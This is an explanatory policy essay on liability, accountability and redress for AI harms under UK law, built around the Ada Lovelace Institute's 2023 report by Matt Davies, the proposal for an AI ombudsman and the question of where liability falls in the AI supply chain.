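# Matt Davies on liability, accountability and redress for AI harms in the UK

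## Matt Davies, his 2023 report and the UK law it addresses

Matt Davies is a policy researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, which studies how data and AI affect people and society. He wrote the institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), a response to the British government's plans for AI. Most of its 58 pages cover what regulators oversee, what powers they have and how much money they need. Davies also discusses what happens after an AI system has harmed someone. A person who loses a loan or a job because of an algorithm may struggle to find anyone who is obliged to put it right, and the company that ends up paying may not be the one that could have prevented the harm.

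### Davies's career and the authorship of the report

Davies was formerly UK Public Policy Lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute. The role involved leading the Institute's efforts to influence British rules on data and AI, according to the *Matt Davies* page of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The Institute's *Matt Davies* page now lists Davies as Economic and Social Policy Lead, a job concerned with how public services and institutions might need to change as AI spreads. The *Matt Davies* page of Cambridge University's Bennett School lists the same title.

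Before joining the Institute, Davies was a senior member of the policy team at the Open Data Institute. Earlier jobs in the Labour Party included advising members of the Shadow Cabinet and working as a researcher for Chi Onwurah MP, at one time the shadow science minister. Davies is also a postgraduate research student at the London School of Economics, specialising in the political philosophy of AI. Davies's background is in policy and political theory rather than legal practice, and the Institute used an outside law firm, AWO, for the legal analysis in the 2023 report.

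According to the acknowledgements, Davies wrote the report with "substantive contributions" from Michael Birtwistle and Octavia Reeve. However, the Institute presented the recommendations as its own current thinking, took sole responsibility for the contents and asked readers to cite it as the author. It also held two roundtables, with guests including people from DeepMind, the Trades Union Congress, the consumer group Which? and the data protection regulator, and said that attendance did not imply endorsement.

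Proposals in the 2023 report are best attributed to the Institute ("the Institute recommended"), even though Davies drafted them. Davies's personal opinions are those given in talks or in articles under Davies's own name. Work that the Institute published under other names, such as Ian Brown's 2023 paper on accountability in AI supply chains, belongs to those writers. A similar conclusion from a parliamentary committee or a group of lawyers supports the Institute's case only to the extent that they used their own evidence.

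### The white paper of March 2023

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace the policy Davies was responding to back to 2018, when the prevailing British view was that existing regulators should govern AI at the point of use. Under this approach, for example, the financial regulator supervises how a bank uses an AI model to make lending decisions, but nobody supervises the company that built the model. Successive governments kept to this position in a national AI strategy in 2021 and a policy paper in 2022.

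In March 2023 the government set out the approach in full in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a formal statement of policy). It contained five principles: AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable; the organisations behind them should be suitably open about them and able to explain them; the systems should treat people fairly; somebody should be answerable for them; and people should be able to contest their results and obtain redress.

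Existing regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, were to interpret these principles and act on them in their own fields. "Central functions" inside government would monitor risks across the economy and help regulators to co-ordinate. The government planned no new AI regulator and, at first, no AI statute. Ministers said only that they would consider a legal duty on regulators to "have regard" to the principles. The European Union, by contrast, was then preparing its AI Act, with binding requirements that depend on how dangerous a system is.

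The lack of a statute matters a good deal to people harmed by AI. "Contestability and redress" was one of the five principles, but it was only guidance to regulators about the outcomes they should aim for. It gave nobody a new right to enforce in court, and a regulator that did little about it would not have broken the law.

That much has not changed. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to legislate on the most advanced AI systems, but Ritchie and colleagues noted in July 2025 that it had not yet done so. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, described the legal landscape as "patchy and confused" and called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator.

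### Coverage, capability and urgency

The Institute proposed to judge the white paper by whether it would deal with AI harms and whether, where harm still occurred, the people affected could contest the decision or obtain redress. It set three tests (coverage, capability and urgency) and grouped 18 recommendations under them.

Coverage asks whether the principles would take effect across the whole economy. They depended on regulators, and the Institute pointed out that large parts of British life have no regulator with overall charge of them. Its examples were recruitment and employment, policing, education, the administration of benefits, and retail. Recommendations 1 to 4, on rights and redress, all belong here:

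1. Rethink the parts of the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, then before Parliament, that would weaken existing safeguards, including the limits on automated decisions.
2. Review the rights that people have under data protection and equality law, and legislate for new ones where necessary.
3. Publish a single statement of the rights and protections that people can expect when they deal with AI, or with organisations that use it.
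4. Explore setting up an AI ombudsman.

The Institute saw these four recommendations together as a route to "the minimum viable standard of protection". Recommendations 1 to 3 concern people's legal rights and whether people know about them. Only the ombudsman proposal would give people a new place to take a complaint.

There was some public demand for a way to appeal. In a nationally representative survey that the Institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute, 59% of people said that clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision would make them more comfortable with the technology. Slightly more, 62%, wanted laws and regulations. The survey doesn't establish which kind of appeal body would work, or whether people would use it.

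The capability test covers regulators' powers and funding. Some regulators cannot compel a company to hand over data or code. The two that cover every sector, the Information Commissioner's Office (data protection) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, have very broad responsibilities for their size. By comparison, the Institute observed, regulation in fields such as civil aviation and nuclear power receives tens of millions of pounds or more a year.

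The report lists Recommendation 8, to clarify the law on AI liability, under capability rather than with the recommendations on redress. This fits the Institute's reasons for making the recommendation. The Institute was interested in liability mainly as an incentive, and thought that whichever company is best able to prevent a harm should face the prospect of paying for it. Compensating the person harmed is a different aim, and a rule that serves one aim well may do little for the other.

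The government expected a first version of its framework by mid-2024. The Institute saw the matter as urgent because it feared that foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many different products are built, would by then be embedded in everyday services. It asked ministers to set aside parliamentary time and listed clarification of the liability rules among the changes likely to need an Act of Parliament, but it did not draft one. Its recommendations on redress and liability mostly use the verbs "review", "explore" and "clarify", which leaves a lot of the design open.

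### Liability, accountability and redress

Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or put it right. Accountability is wider, and an organisation is accountable if it has to explain its conduct to someone who can impose consequences, such as a regulator, a court or Parliament. Redress is what the harmed person can obtain, such as compensation, a corrected decision or an apology, and the process for getting it. The white paper had one principle on accountability and another on redress, but none on liability.

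Suppose a warehouse company buys an AI tool to plan its shifts. Data protection law requires the company to assess the risks before it uses such a tool on its staff's personal data, but the company doesn't do so. The tool spreads one worker's shifts across the week, so the worker has to give up a second job. The worker's contract allows the company to set the hours, the tool treats every group of staff alike, and a proper assessment would not have changed the rota.

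The company is accountable here because the data protection regulator can demand an explanation and fine it, though none of the fine would go to the worker. But the company probably owes the worker nothing. In a similar scenario, AWO found that data protection and equality law allow claims for some harms that a shift-planning tool can cause, but not for worse working conditions in general. If the manager listened to a complaint and changed the rota anyway, the worker would have redress even though nobody was liable.

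The same example includes the three parties that matter most in arguments about AI liability. The software firm is the developer, because it built the tool. The warehouse company is the deployer, because it uses the tool. The worker is the affected person, because the tool makes decisions about them. The worker did not choose the tool, may never see it and has no contract with the developer.

Real supply chains are usually longer. The Institute's diagram has separate layers for the companies that supply data, provide computing power, train the foundation model, host it and build an application on it, with the application's user at the bottom. One company may fill several layers. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gave the number of participants as a reason why it can be unclear who is responsible for what an AI system produces in *AI and the Law* (2025). It also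 warned that if legal uncertainty makes insurance hard to get, people who are harmed may be left without help, or the public may have to pay for it.

### The legal routes to a remedy

An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. Someone harmed by one needs legal grounds for a claim against a person or an organisation.

The most thorough recent guide to those grounds is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a Legal Statement on unintended harm. Six barristers, including Lavy and Munden, drafted it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology. They published the final text in July 2026, three years after Davies's report. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), they concluded that English law can largely cope without a special regime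 for AI. The statement is not binding, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, and courts have so far decided few cases that could confirm it. It also leaves out data protection and the use of AI by public authorities, two of the areas that most concerned the Institute.

Companies in a supply chain mostly settle by contract who will bear which losses. A party that breaks a contract must normally compensate the other, subject to any limits they have agreed. Whittaker, a solicitor who sat on the statement's expert group, reports in the summary *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that AI poses no special difficulty for contract law. But contract law is of limited use to affected people. The warehouse worker has a contract with the employer but none with the developer, and a rejected job applicant would have no contract with either.

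Where there is no contract, the main route to redress is negligence. The claimant has to show that the other party owed them a duty to take reasonable care, breached it, and caused a foreseeable kind of harm as a result. A careless deployer is likely to be liable. Causation can be difficult to prove when nobody can explain why the system did what it did, but Whittaker notes that the courts can relax the usual test.

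Under the product liability rules in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the producer of a defective product is strictly liable for death, personal injury and some damage to property, so the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. At present, these rules help only if the AI is part of a physical object, such as a robot. Software on its own is unlikely to count as "goods", so a faulty shift-planning tool would fall outside the Act even if it led to an injury. The Law Commission is reviewing this point.

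Data protection law, by contrast, gives rights to anyone whose personal data an organisation uses, with or without a contract. The main statute is the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's data protection regulation that Britain kept after Brexit. When Davies was writing, Article 22 prohibited organisations, with some exceptions, from making decisions with "legal or similarly significant" effects by automated means alone. The regulator can enforce these rules, but anyone seeking compensation for a breach generally has to bring a civil claim.

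If the warehouse tool had given worse shifts to women than to men, the worker could have brought a discrimination claim against the employer in an employment tribunal under the Equality Act 2010. The Act protects people only in relation to listed characteristics such as sex, race and disability, so a system that treats everyone equally badly does not breach it.

The accounts of contract and negligence here describe the law of England and Wales; Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own legal systems. The UK GDPR applies throughout the United Kingdom. The Equality Act applies in England, Wales and Scotland but mostly not in Northern Ireland, which has separate equality legislation.

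## Gaps in redress and the proposal for an AI ombudsman

Most of these legal routes depend on the affected person taking the first step. They have to discover that an AI system harmed them, find enough evidence to prove it, and afford the cost of a claim. A right to redress is worth little to someone who can't do all three. Much of the Ada Lovelace Institute's case for new institutions rests on this gap between having legal rights and being able to use them.

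Regulators could in principle make up for gaps in redress, because stopping a harmful system also protects people who would never have complained. The Institute found that this rarely happened, partly because the two regulators that cover every sector were overstretched and the Equality and Human Rights Commission lacked enforcement powers. That often leaves people to go to court, which is slow and expensive. Civil society experts at an Institute workshop said that backlogs in under-resourced courts and tribunals put redress out of many people's reach.

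Proving a claim is a separate difficulty. Discrimination law helps claimants somewhat, because once a worker has proved facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. But the worker still has to find those first facts, and the employer or the developer holds the records of how the software treated everyone else.

### AWO's three scenarios

The Institute asked the law firm AWO to test the law against three hypothetical cases. In the first, an employer uses an AI system to allocate shifts. In the second, a lender analyses a mortgage applicant's biometric data (measurements of the body, such as the face or voice). In the third, the Department for Work and Pensions uses a chatbot built on a foundation model to advise benefits applicants. AWO assumed that ministers had implemented the white paper and that Parliament had passed the Data Protection and Digital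 Information Bill as it then stood. It rated each case on the same five questions.

| Question | Shift allocation | Mortgage assessment | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law make the decision-maker consider the risks in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator be likely to prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover the harm and find evidence of it? | Low/medium | Poor | Poor |
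| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is it practical to enforce that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

The shift worker has some rights under data protection and equality law but no realistic way to use them. They would have to go to court to get compensation for a data protection breach, and whether they can bring a claim under employment law depends on their legal status.

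In the other two cases an ombudsman already existed. The Financial Ombudsman Service resolves complaints about lenders free of charge. Someone who receives bad advice from the DWP's chatbot can use the department's own scheme for maladministration, take the complaint on to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, or appeal against the benefit decision. This contrast is the best support in AWO's analysis for an AI ombudsman, but it compares only three cases, which the Institute chose and which differ in other ways too.

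The "practical" rating for the benefits applicant also looks generous. AWO noted that the DWP scheme is voluntary and may not cover all the losses caused by a mistake, such as debts someone might run up after the chatbot wrongly tells them not to apply. In *Ombudsperson system needs greater human rights focus*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the government to review another obstacle, the requirement that an MP approve a complaint before the Parliamentary Ombudsman could take it.

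A free complaints service is no use to people who don't know they have something to complain about. AWO rated the chances of discovering and proving the harm as poor in both cases with an ombudsman. The mortgage applicant would struggle to work out how the algorithm reached its result, even after using their UK GDPR rights to information. The benefits applicant would depend on non-binding guidance and on data protection rules that did not oblige the DWP to explain an automated decision when it made it.

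Michael Birtwistle, the Institute's associate director for law and policy, later described AWO's findings in stronger terms, saying that the mechanisms for exercising data and human rights "will not function in most cases for most people" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). The 2023 ratings do not establish this, because AWO considered enforcement practical in two of the three cases, and three hypothetical cases cannot show what happens to most people. They do identify where a person is likely to get stuck, which is different for the worker and the mortgage applicant.

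### What the ombudsman would do

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed an AI ombudsman mainly for people like the shift worker, because it wanted a way to resolve disputes in sectors that had no formal mechanism. The ombudsman would be a single point of contact for citizens, consumers and workers, who could complain without first deciding whether their problem fell under data protection, discrimination or employment law. It would help to resolve the complaint or, if it could not, direct the person to the right regulator.

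The ombudsman would also give ministers and regulators a better idea of the harms people experience and whether they obtain redress, because complaints would go to one body. A regulator may never hear about a problem that affects many people slightly, or that nobody recognises as a matter for that regulator. The Institute also wanted public money for trade unions, consumer groups and local organisations, so that they could help people to complain and report harms themselves.

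The government was piloting an advice service that would answer companies' questions on behalf of several regulators, and had proposed a "sandbox" where companies could try out AI products under supervision. The Institute pointed out that nobody had proposed an equivalent for the public. It suggested starting with a pilot, which it thought would be a "relatively modest investment".

A pilot could show how many people complain and what they complain about, but it could not by itself make companies change their systems. The Institute suggested that a "backstop regulator", linked to the ombudsman, could do this by enforcing the white paper's principles in sectors without their own regulator. The ombudsman would handle the individual worker's complaint, while the backstop regulator would deal with the employer's general use of the tool.

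This outline leaves some basic matters open, including whose side the ombudsman would be on. The Institute wrote of a mandate "to represent the individual", in contrast to regulators, who have to balance different interests. An ombudsman that decides complaints normally has to be impartial. A body that argues the worker's case is closer to an advice service or a public advocate, and an employer would have good reason to object if the same body then ruled on the dispute.

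The Institute also did not specify whether the ombudsman's decisions would be binding. Among existing schemes, a Financial Ombudsman Service decision binds the lender if the customer accepts it, while the Parliamentary Ombudsman can only recommend a remedy and rely on political pressure. A government department will usually feel that pressure, but a small recruitment firm or an overseas software company may not. In the unregulated parts of the private sector, an ombudsman without binding powers would depend heavily on companies' goodwill.

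The standard the ombudsman applied would matter just as much. The Financial Ombudsman Service decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, which can go beyond the customer's legal rights. With a similar remit, an AI ombudsman could have told the warehouse company to reconsider the rota that cost its worker a second job. If it could only apply existing law, it would have had to reject the complaint, because the worker had no legal claim.

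The most obvious practical objection to an AI ombudsman is overlap with other bodies. The Joint Committee on Human Rights once decided against a similar idea, a separate ombudsman for human rights. According to the trade publication Local Government Lawyer, the committee said the parliamentary and local government ombudsmen already took human rights into account and that "creating a new additional role risks creating confusion".

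That objection is strongest in lending and benefits, where an AI ombudsman would duplicate existing schemes, and much weaker in recruitment or shift planning, where there is no general ombudsman. The Institute's proposal seems to have conflicting aims, because a body confined to the gaps would not be a single point of contact for everyone. The simplest way to reconcile them would be for the AI ombudsman to accept any complaint, pass those about lenders to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and keep the ones that nobody else could handle. The Institute did say that the AI ombudsman would have to work closely with the ombudsmen and regulators for each sector.

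### The mortgage applicant who never finds out

Suppose the lender's system marks an applicant down because of something in the biometric data, and the lender sends a standard refusal letter. The applicant assumes their income was too low and applies elsewhere. The Financial Ombudsman Service could have dealt with a complaint, but neither it nor an AI ombudsman would receive one, because the applicant doesn't know the biometric data affected the decision.

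The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed strengthening people's rights to information so that they could see the reasoning behind specific decisions about them, as well as general information about the system. The right would cover partly automated decisions too, so a lender could not avoid it by having an employee look at the computer's recommendation. The Institute also opposed plans to let organisations keep fewer records, since a lender needs records to explain its decision to an applicant.

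This would help, although an explanation of one decision is limited as evidence. The applicant might learn that a facial measurement lowered the score. But to show discrimination, they would need to know whether the lender had accepted other people with the same finances, and only someone with access to many applications could make that comparison. The Institute therefore also wanted every regulator to be able to inspect the data and code behind a system.

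Other people can sometimes complain when the person harmed cannot. AWO pointed out that the Financial Conduct Authority may learn of a problem through a "super-complaint", which an approved consumer body makes about harm to consumers in general. An ombudsman could also look for problems without waiting for a complaint. The Joint Committee on Human Rights noted that public services ombudsmen in Wales and Northern Ireland can start investigations on their own initiative, whereas the parliamentary and local government ombudsmen could not. The Institute did not mention this power in its outline of an AI ombudsman, though it could be more useful than the single point of contact for harms that people do not notice.

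### The dispute over automated decisions

While the Institute was calling for stronger rights, the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill was set to loosen the rules on automated decisions. Davies criticised the change in an interview with The Standard, quoted in Decision Marketing's *Govt warned AI 'light touch' will cause weighty issues*. The examples were a business that uses AI to decide on a loan or mortgage, and an employer that dismisses someone because of an AI system's assessment of their productivity. "At the moment, it's prohibited by law," Davies said, adding that a human had to be involved. Under the bill, organisations would only need safeguards, and Davies said that "the burden of proof is now on the individual".

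A government spokesman disagreed and said the bill preserved the existing protections. People would still receive information about automated decisions and could still challenge them and have them corrected where appropriate.

"Prohibited" was too strong. Garden Court Chambers' *Artificial intelligence and automated decision making in public bodies* (2024) lists three exceptions to the ban in Article 22 of the UK GDPR. An organisation could make such a decision if it was necessary for a contract with the person, if domestic law required or authorised it, or if the person had given explicit consent. A lender might well have relied on the contract exception or asked for consent, so the loan decision in Davies's example was not always unlawful. The Institute's written report more accurately described a prohibition "with a handful of exceptions".

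"Burden of proof" was also a loose term for the change that the Ada Lovelace Institute described in its report, because lawyers use it to mean who has to convince a court. Under Article 22, an organisation needed an exception before it could leave a significant decision to a machine. The bill would have allowed many more of these decisions from the start, provided that people could contest them afterwards. The effort would therefore shift to the individual, who would have to notice a bad decision and challenge it. This criticism is fair, and the spokesman's reply did not address it, because a right to challenge a decision is not the same protection as a rule against making it.

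The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved before the general election of July 2024. The new Labour government dropped some of the bill's provisions, including the plan to relax the rules on impact assessments, but kept the main change on automated decisions in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

The Act replaced Article 22 with new provisions. For most personal data, an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions. It has to tell people about significant automated decisions, let them comment on and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. These rules cover only decisions without "meaningful human involvement", so their reach depends on how much attention an employee has to pay before a decision stops counting as automated.

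Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Act had widened the conditions for automated decisions, and predicted that it would probably magnify existing problems with redress as more organisations adopted the technology. The effect will depend partly on whether lenders and employers give applicants proper notice of automated refusals, and on whether regulators check that they do, because an applicant who receives this notice is in a better position than one who receives only a standard letter.

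### AI assistants

In all three of AWO's original scenarios, an organisation chooses an AI system that affects someone else. In December 2025 the Institute published *The Regulation of Delegation*, a study of advanced AI assistants, which people choose for themselves. The Institute uses this term for conversational tools that are built on foundation models, adapt closely to their user and take on a human-like role, such as adviser or companion.

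AWO again supplied the legal analysis. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants*, the study uses scenarios to examine how data protection, consumer, contract and human rights law would apply. It concludes that the law of England and Wales gives "insufficient protection" against the harms that assistants are likely to cause. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) quotes a stronger phrase, "no meaningful protection". The milder wording matches the study's findings better, since the study also found that some law does apply, though awkwardly and with a lot of uncertainty.

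People who use an AI assistant know that they are using AI, but they may not realise its advice is wrong until they have acted on it, and sometimes the loss falls on someone else. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) gives the example of British lawyers who put their clients' cases at risk by citing cases that a chatbot had invented. A notice that says "you are talking to an AI" would not have helped those clients.

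The study extends the Institute's argument to a newer technology, but it does not independently confirm the 2023 findings, because the same law firm used much the same method. It also describes what the law would allow in hypothetical situations, so it cannot show how often people suffer these harms.

Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights two real examples. A Norwegian man asked a chatbot about himself, and it falsely told him that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. It gave his town correctly and his children's ages roughly correctly. The company had little to say when he complained, and he later took legal action. Jess Smith, a Paralympian born without part of one arm, found that an AI tool could not enhance her picture without adding the missing limb. Its maker also had little to offer her. Unlike the mortgage applicant,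 both knew what had gone wrong and who had made the system, but this knowledge did little to help them.

### The Joint Committee's report of September 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its own conclusions in September 2026, after receiving more than 70 written submissions and holding ten evidence sessions with witnesses including technology companies, regulators and the AI minister. Birtwistle also gave evidence, so the Institute had some influence on the inquiry, but the committee had far more evidence than AWO's scenarios. It concluded that AI particularly threatens the rights to an effective remedy, equality and privacy, and that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them.

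The committee's proposals deal more directly with undiscovered harm than an ombudsman would. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that organisations would have to disclose their use of AI wherever it could significantly affect people, and give "a full and comprehensible explanation" of its purpose. The committee also wanted stronger rules on automated decisions, and rejected the idea that a decision is safe just because a human is present. A lender whose employee approved the computer's results without considering them would not meet that standard.

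The committee did not recommend an AI ombudsman, and neither the Conservative government of 2023 nor its Labour successors set one up. The nearest equivalent is the committee's proposed AI regulator. The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), calls it a "central point of contact" for concerns about AI, which is close to the Institute's phrase. The regulator would monitor harms, issue codes of practice and punish wrongdoing, combining the ombudsman's role of gathering complaints with the backstop regulator's enforcement powers. However, the announcement does not mention any power to award compensation or settle an individual's dispute.

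A new regulator would also need money. When existing regulators gave evidence to the committee in February 2026, their main concern was a shortage of resources, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. At least 13 of them already had responsibilities relating to AI. The shortage persisted three years after AWO had pointed it out at the two regulators that cover every sector.

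The government missed its 14 November 2026 deadline to respond to the committee, and had still not published a reply on 17 November. In a September letter to the Commons business committee, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 18 November the business committee published its own report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), which is mainly about the safety of the most advanced models. The report lists inadequate liability and redress mechanisms among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework, and suggests a set of "digital rights" with remedies attached.

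## Who in the AI supply chain should bear liability

A person who obtains a remedy for an AI harm is likely to get it from the organisation that used the system, because that is the organisation they dealt with. In Recommendation 8 of *Regulating AI in the UK*, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that more of the cost should fall further up the supply chain. A reader could accept some steps of this argument and reject others.

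### The argument of Recommendation 8

1. Liability should fall on whoever is best able to reduce a risk, because the prospect of paying gives them a reason to do so.
2. For many risks, that is a developer near the top of the supply chain.
3. Contracts could in theory put the liability there, but "market dynamics" may push it towards smaller organisations and members of the public at the other end.
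4. Britain is stronger in products and services that use AI models than in building the models, so it stands to lose from this.
5. Parliament should therefore clarify the law on AI liability, and perhaps redistribute the liability.

The Institute gave little argument for the second step in Recommendation 8 but defended it elsewhere in the report, pointing out that an error in a foundation model can affect every application that relies on the model. Regulators that act only at the point of use may struggle to reach the company that made the error. The Institute also accepted that it can be hard to tell whether the developer or the deployer is better placed to fix a particular problem. It wanted liability distributed "proportionately", a more modest aim than moving all of it to developers.

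### A £200,000 claim against a recruitment agency

In a hypothetical case, a small recruitment agency pays £12,000 a year for software that ranks job applicants. The contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. The software marks down applicants from one ethnic group because of a flaw that the developer could have found by testing. The agency could not have found the flaw itself because it has no access to the underlying model. The rejected applicants bring a discrimination claim that costs the agency £200,000. The agency recovers £12,000 from the developer and pays the remaining £188,000 itself.

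The cap makes no difference to the applicants as long as the agency can pay. If the claim bankrupts the agency and it has no insurance, they may receive only part of what it owes them.

The cap also affects whether the developer tests the software. Suppose ten agencies use it, a proper test costs £50,000, and without the test there is a one in ten chance that all ten will face a claim of this size. The expected loss is a tenth of £2 million, or £200,000, so the test is well worth its cost. But the cap limits the developer's total liability to £120,000 across its ten customers, so its own expected loss is only £12,000. Unless it is worried about its reputation, it saves money by skipping the test. Each agency has an expected loss of £18,800, which is too little to justify paying for a £50,000 test alone, even if the developer allowed one.

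If the developer were liable for the full amount, it would run the test and could recover the cost by charging each agency £5,000 more. The agencies would then pay for their own protection, but much less than the losses they avoid. This is the best economic argument for Recommendation 8, and it depends on the developer being able to prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else.

Suppose instead that the software learns from examples each customer supplies. The agency gives it ten years of hiring decisions in which its staff favoured men. The developer cannot see these confidential records, but it has told customers to check theirs for bias. The agency doesn't check, the software learns the same bias, and rejected women bring a £200,000 claim. Only the agency could have prevented this. Making the developer pay would give the agency less reason to check its records, so on the Institute's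 own principle the agency should bear the whole cost.

### Evidence on who can prevent harm

A month before Davies's report, the Institute published a more detailed paper on how to divide responsibility, *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023). Brown concluded that companies that deal directly with customers, perhaps small British businesses, will sometimes lack the "power, access or capability" to address every risk. Deployers may need to know how a developer built a system before they can meet their own legal duties. They also need a way to report faults to the supplier that can fix them.

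One of Brown's examples is a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for signs of cancer in lung X-rays. The tool's developer has bought a voice recognition model from another company, so that doctors can dictate comments for the patient's report. Suppose this model transcribes a doctor's comment incorrectly in the report. The hospital can ask doctors to read their reports before they act on them, but it can't retrain the model. Two or even three organisations could each have done something to prevent the harm, which makes this case harder than either version of the recruitment example.

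The source of a fault can also be difficult to identify. Brown cites an analysis that found that Caffe, a framework for building AI systems, relied on more than 130 software libraries. Researchers have shown that a flaw in one common library could crash applications that depended on it. Volunteers maintain many such libraries and give them away, so a rule that always placed liability on whoever made the original error could make people liable who have no money and never sold anything. The Institute noted that open-source models pose challenges for liability.

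Brown based the paper on a rapid review of the literature. It explains convincingly why deployers can't always control the risks they take on, but does not measure how often the developer is better placed to act. Brown's main remedy is for regulators to make companies pass critical information along the supply chain. This would help under any liability rule, since a deployer that knows about a flaw can avoid it, and one that ignores a clear warning has a weaker case for passing on the cost.

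### What AI contracts say

Recommendation 8 cites no contracts as evidence that liability moves towards smaller organisations. Law firms have since described many of the terms the Institute had in mind. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), many agreements for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) ultimately leave the risk with the customer. Suppliers typically provide the software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy and reliability.

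An indemnity, a contractual promise to cover another party's losses, could protect the customer, though Clifford Chance describes the standard ones as narrow. Some suppliers promise, with many caveats, to cover claims that an AI system's output infringes intellectual property. But AI agents often cause other kinds of harm, such as the biased rejection of a job applicant, which is the type of claim the invented agency faced. Even a customer that has set up an agent correctly may bear all the liability.

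The cap in the example is also realistic, and perhaps generous. Kingsley Napley (2026), another law firm, warns businesses that AI suppliers often limit their liability to a fraction of the fees. If the agency's contract had capped liability at half a year's fees, the agency would have recovered only £6,000.

Terms like these can pass through several contracts. A company that builds its product on a frontier model (one of the most advanced) has to accept the model provider's terms, which often disclaim liability for inaccurate output. Pinsent Masons sees a risk that suppliers will pass these limits on to their own customers. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* reports that AI vendors have been reluctant to offer detailed cover for other companies' use of their products.

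These accounts support the Institute's claim about where liability ends up. However, they come from firms that advise on contracts and have an interest in persuading clients to negotiate carefully. None includes a count of how many contracts contain each term. But several firms describe the same pattern independently, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights also concluded in 2026 that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on.

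It is less clear that market power is why suppliers refuse to raise liability caps. Trowers & Hamlins says that small and medium-sized firms may lack the bargaining power to get their own terms, which fits the Institute's explanation. The Institute also pointed to the concentration of the industry, where almost 70% of people with AI doctorates went to work in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. These figures show where the experts work, but they do little to explain the refusals.

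Farrer & Co's *Liability for AI in the supply chain* gives another explanation. The provider of a generic, off-the-shelf system is unlikely to know what a customer will use it for. A supplier that charges £12,000 a year would take a large risk if it accepted unlimited liability for unknown uses, even in a very competitive market. Such limits are also common in ordinary software contracts. If suppliers limit their liability mainly because they don't know how their systems will be used, requiring customers to disclose this might achieve more than action against large technology companies.

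Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a court can refuse to enforce a limit in a supplier's standard terms if the limit is unreasonable. But Farrer & Co expects that customers would find it difficult to challenge an off-the-shelf provider's terms, and the Act usually doesn't help if the contract is under foreign law. £188,000 would also be a lot for most small deployers to risk on a court case.

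The Institute has published a separate report, *Risky Business*, which Whittaker recommends to readers who want to know how these negotiations work in practice.

### The government's liability review and British firms

In 2024, the British government gave early findings from its review of who is liable for AI, in its response to a House of Lords report on large language models. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation*, the government said that gaps in law and regulation made it hard to hold developers to account for risks arising from how their systems operate. These gaps might also be exposing business users to risks they did not fully understand, and so discouraging them from adopting AI.

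This is useful support for Recommendation 8 because the same government had defended using existing law and regulators in its white paper a year earlier. It also adds an economic reason for reform. If a recruitment agency can't estimate how much a tool might cost it, it may not buy the tool, and the developer then loses a sale. But these findings were preliminary, and uncertainty about the law can put a company off even if the law would treat it well. Clarifying the rules would address that uncertainty without moving any liability.

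The case for redistribution depends more on the Institute's claim that Britain's strengths lie downstream. The recommendation gives no figures for this, and "downstream" covers both deployers, such as the recruitment agency, and companies that build applications on someone else's foundation model, many of which are also small. These two groups have different interests.

Suppose a British start-up developed the recruitment software using an American company's foundation model. If Parliament banned the £12,000 cap, the agency could recover its £200,000 from the start-up. But if the flaw came from the foundation model, the American company's disclaimer would still bind the start-up. The reform would then move the loss from one small British firm to another. To give the American company an incentive to prevent such flaws, Parliament would also have to limit the liability it could exclude, or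 allow the affected people to sue it directly.

In a commentary on an American policy report, LawAI, a think tank that specialises in AI law, argues, as the Institute does, that AI companies are often best placed to find cost-effective ways to reduce risk. It would still give developers and their business customers wide freedom to divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who had no chance to negotiate. The agency's contract could then settle who bears the cost of its lost business, but not who is liable to the rejected applicants. This protects affected people better than it protects small deployers, whereas the Institute wanted to help both.

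### The Taskforce's legal statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's conclusion that English law can largely cope with AI harms appears to contradict the case for reform. That conclusion carries a good deal of professional weight. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce and that Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, chairs it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce largely kept the position in its earlier draft after public consultation.

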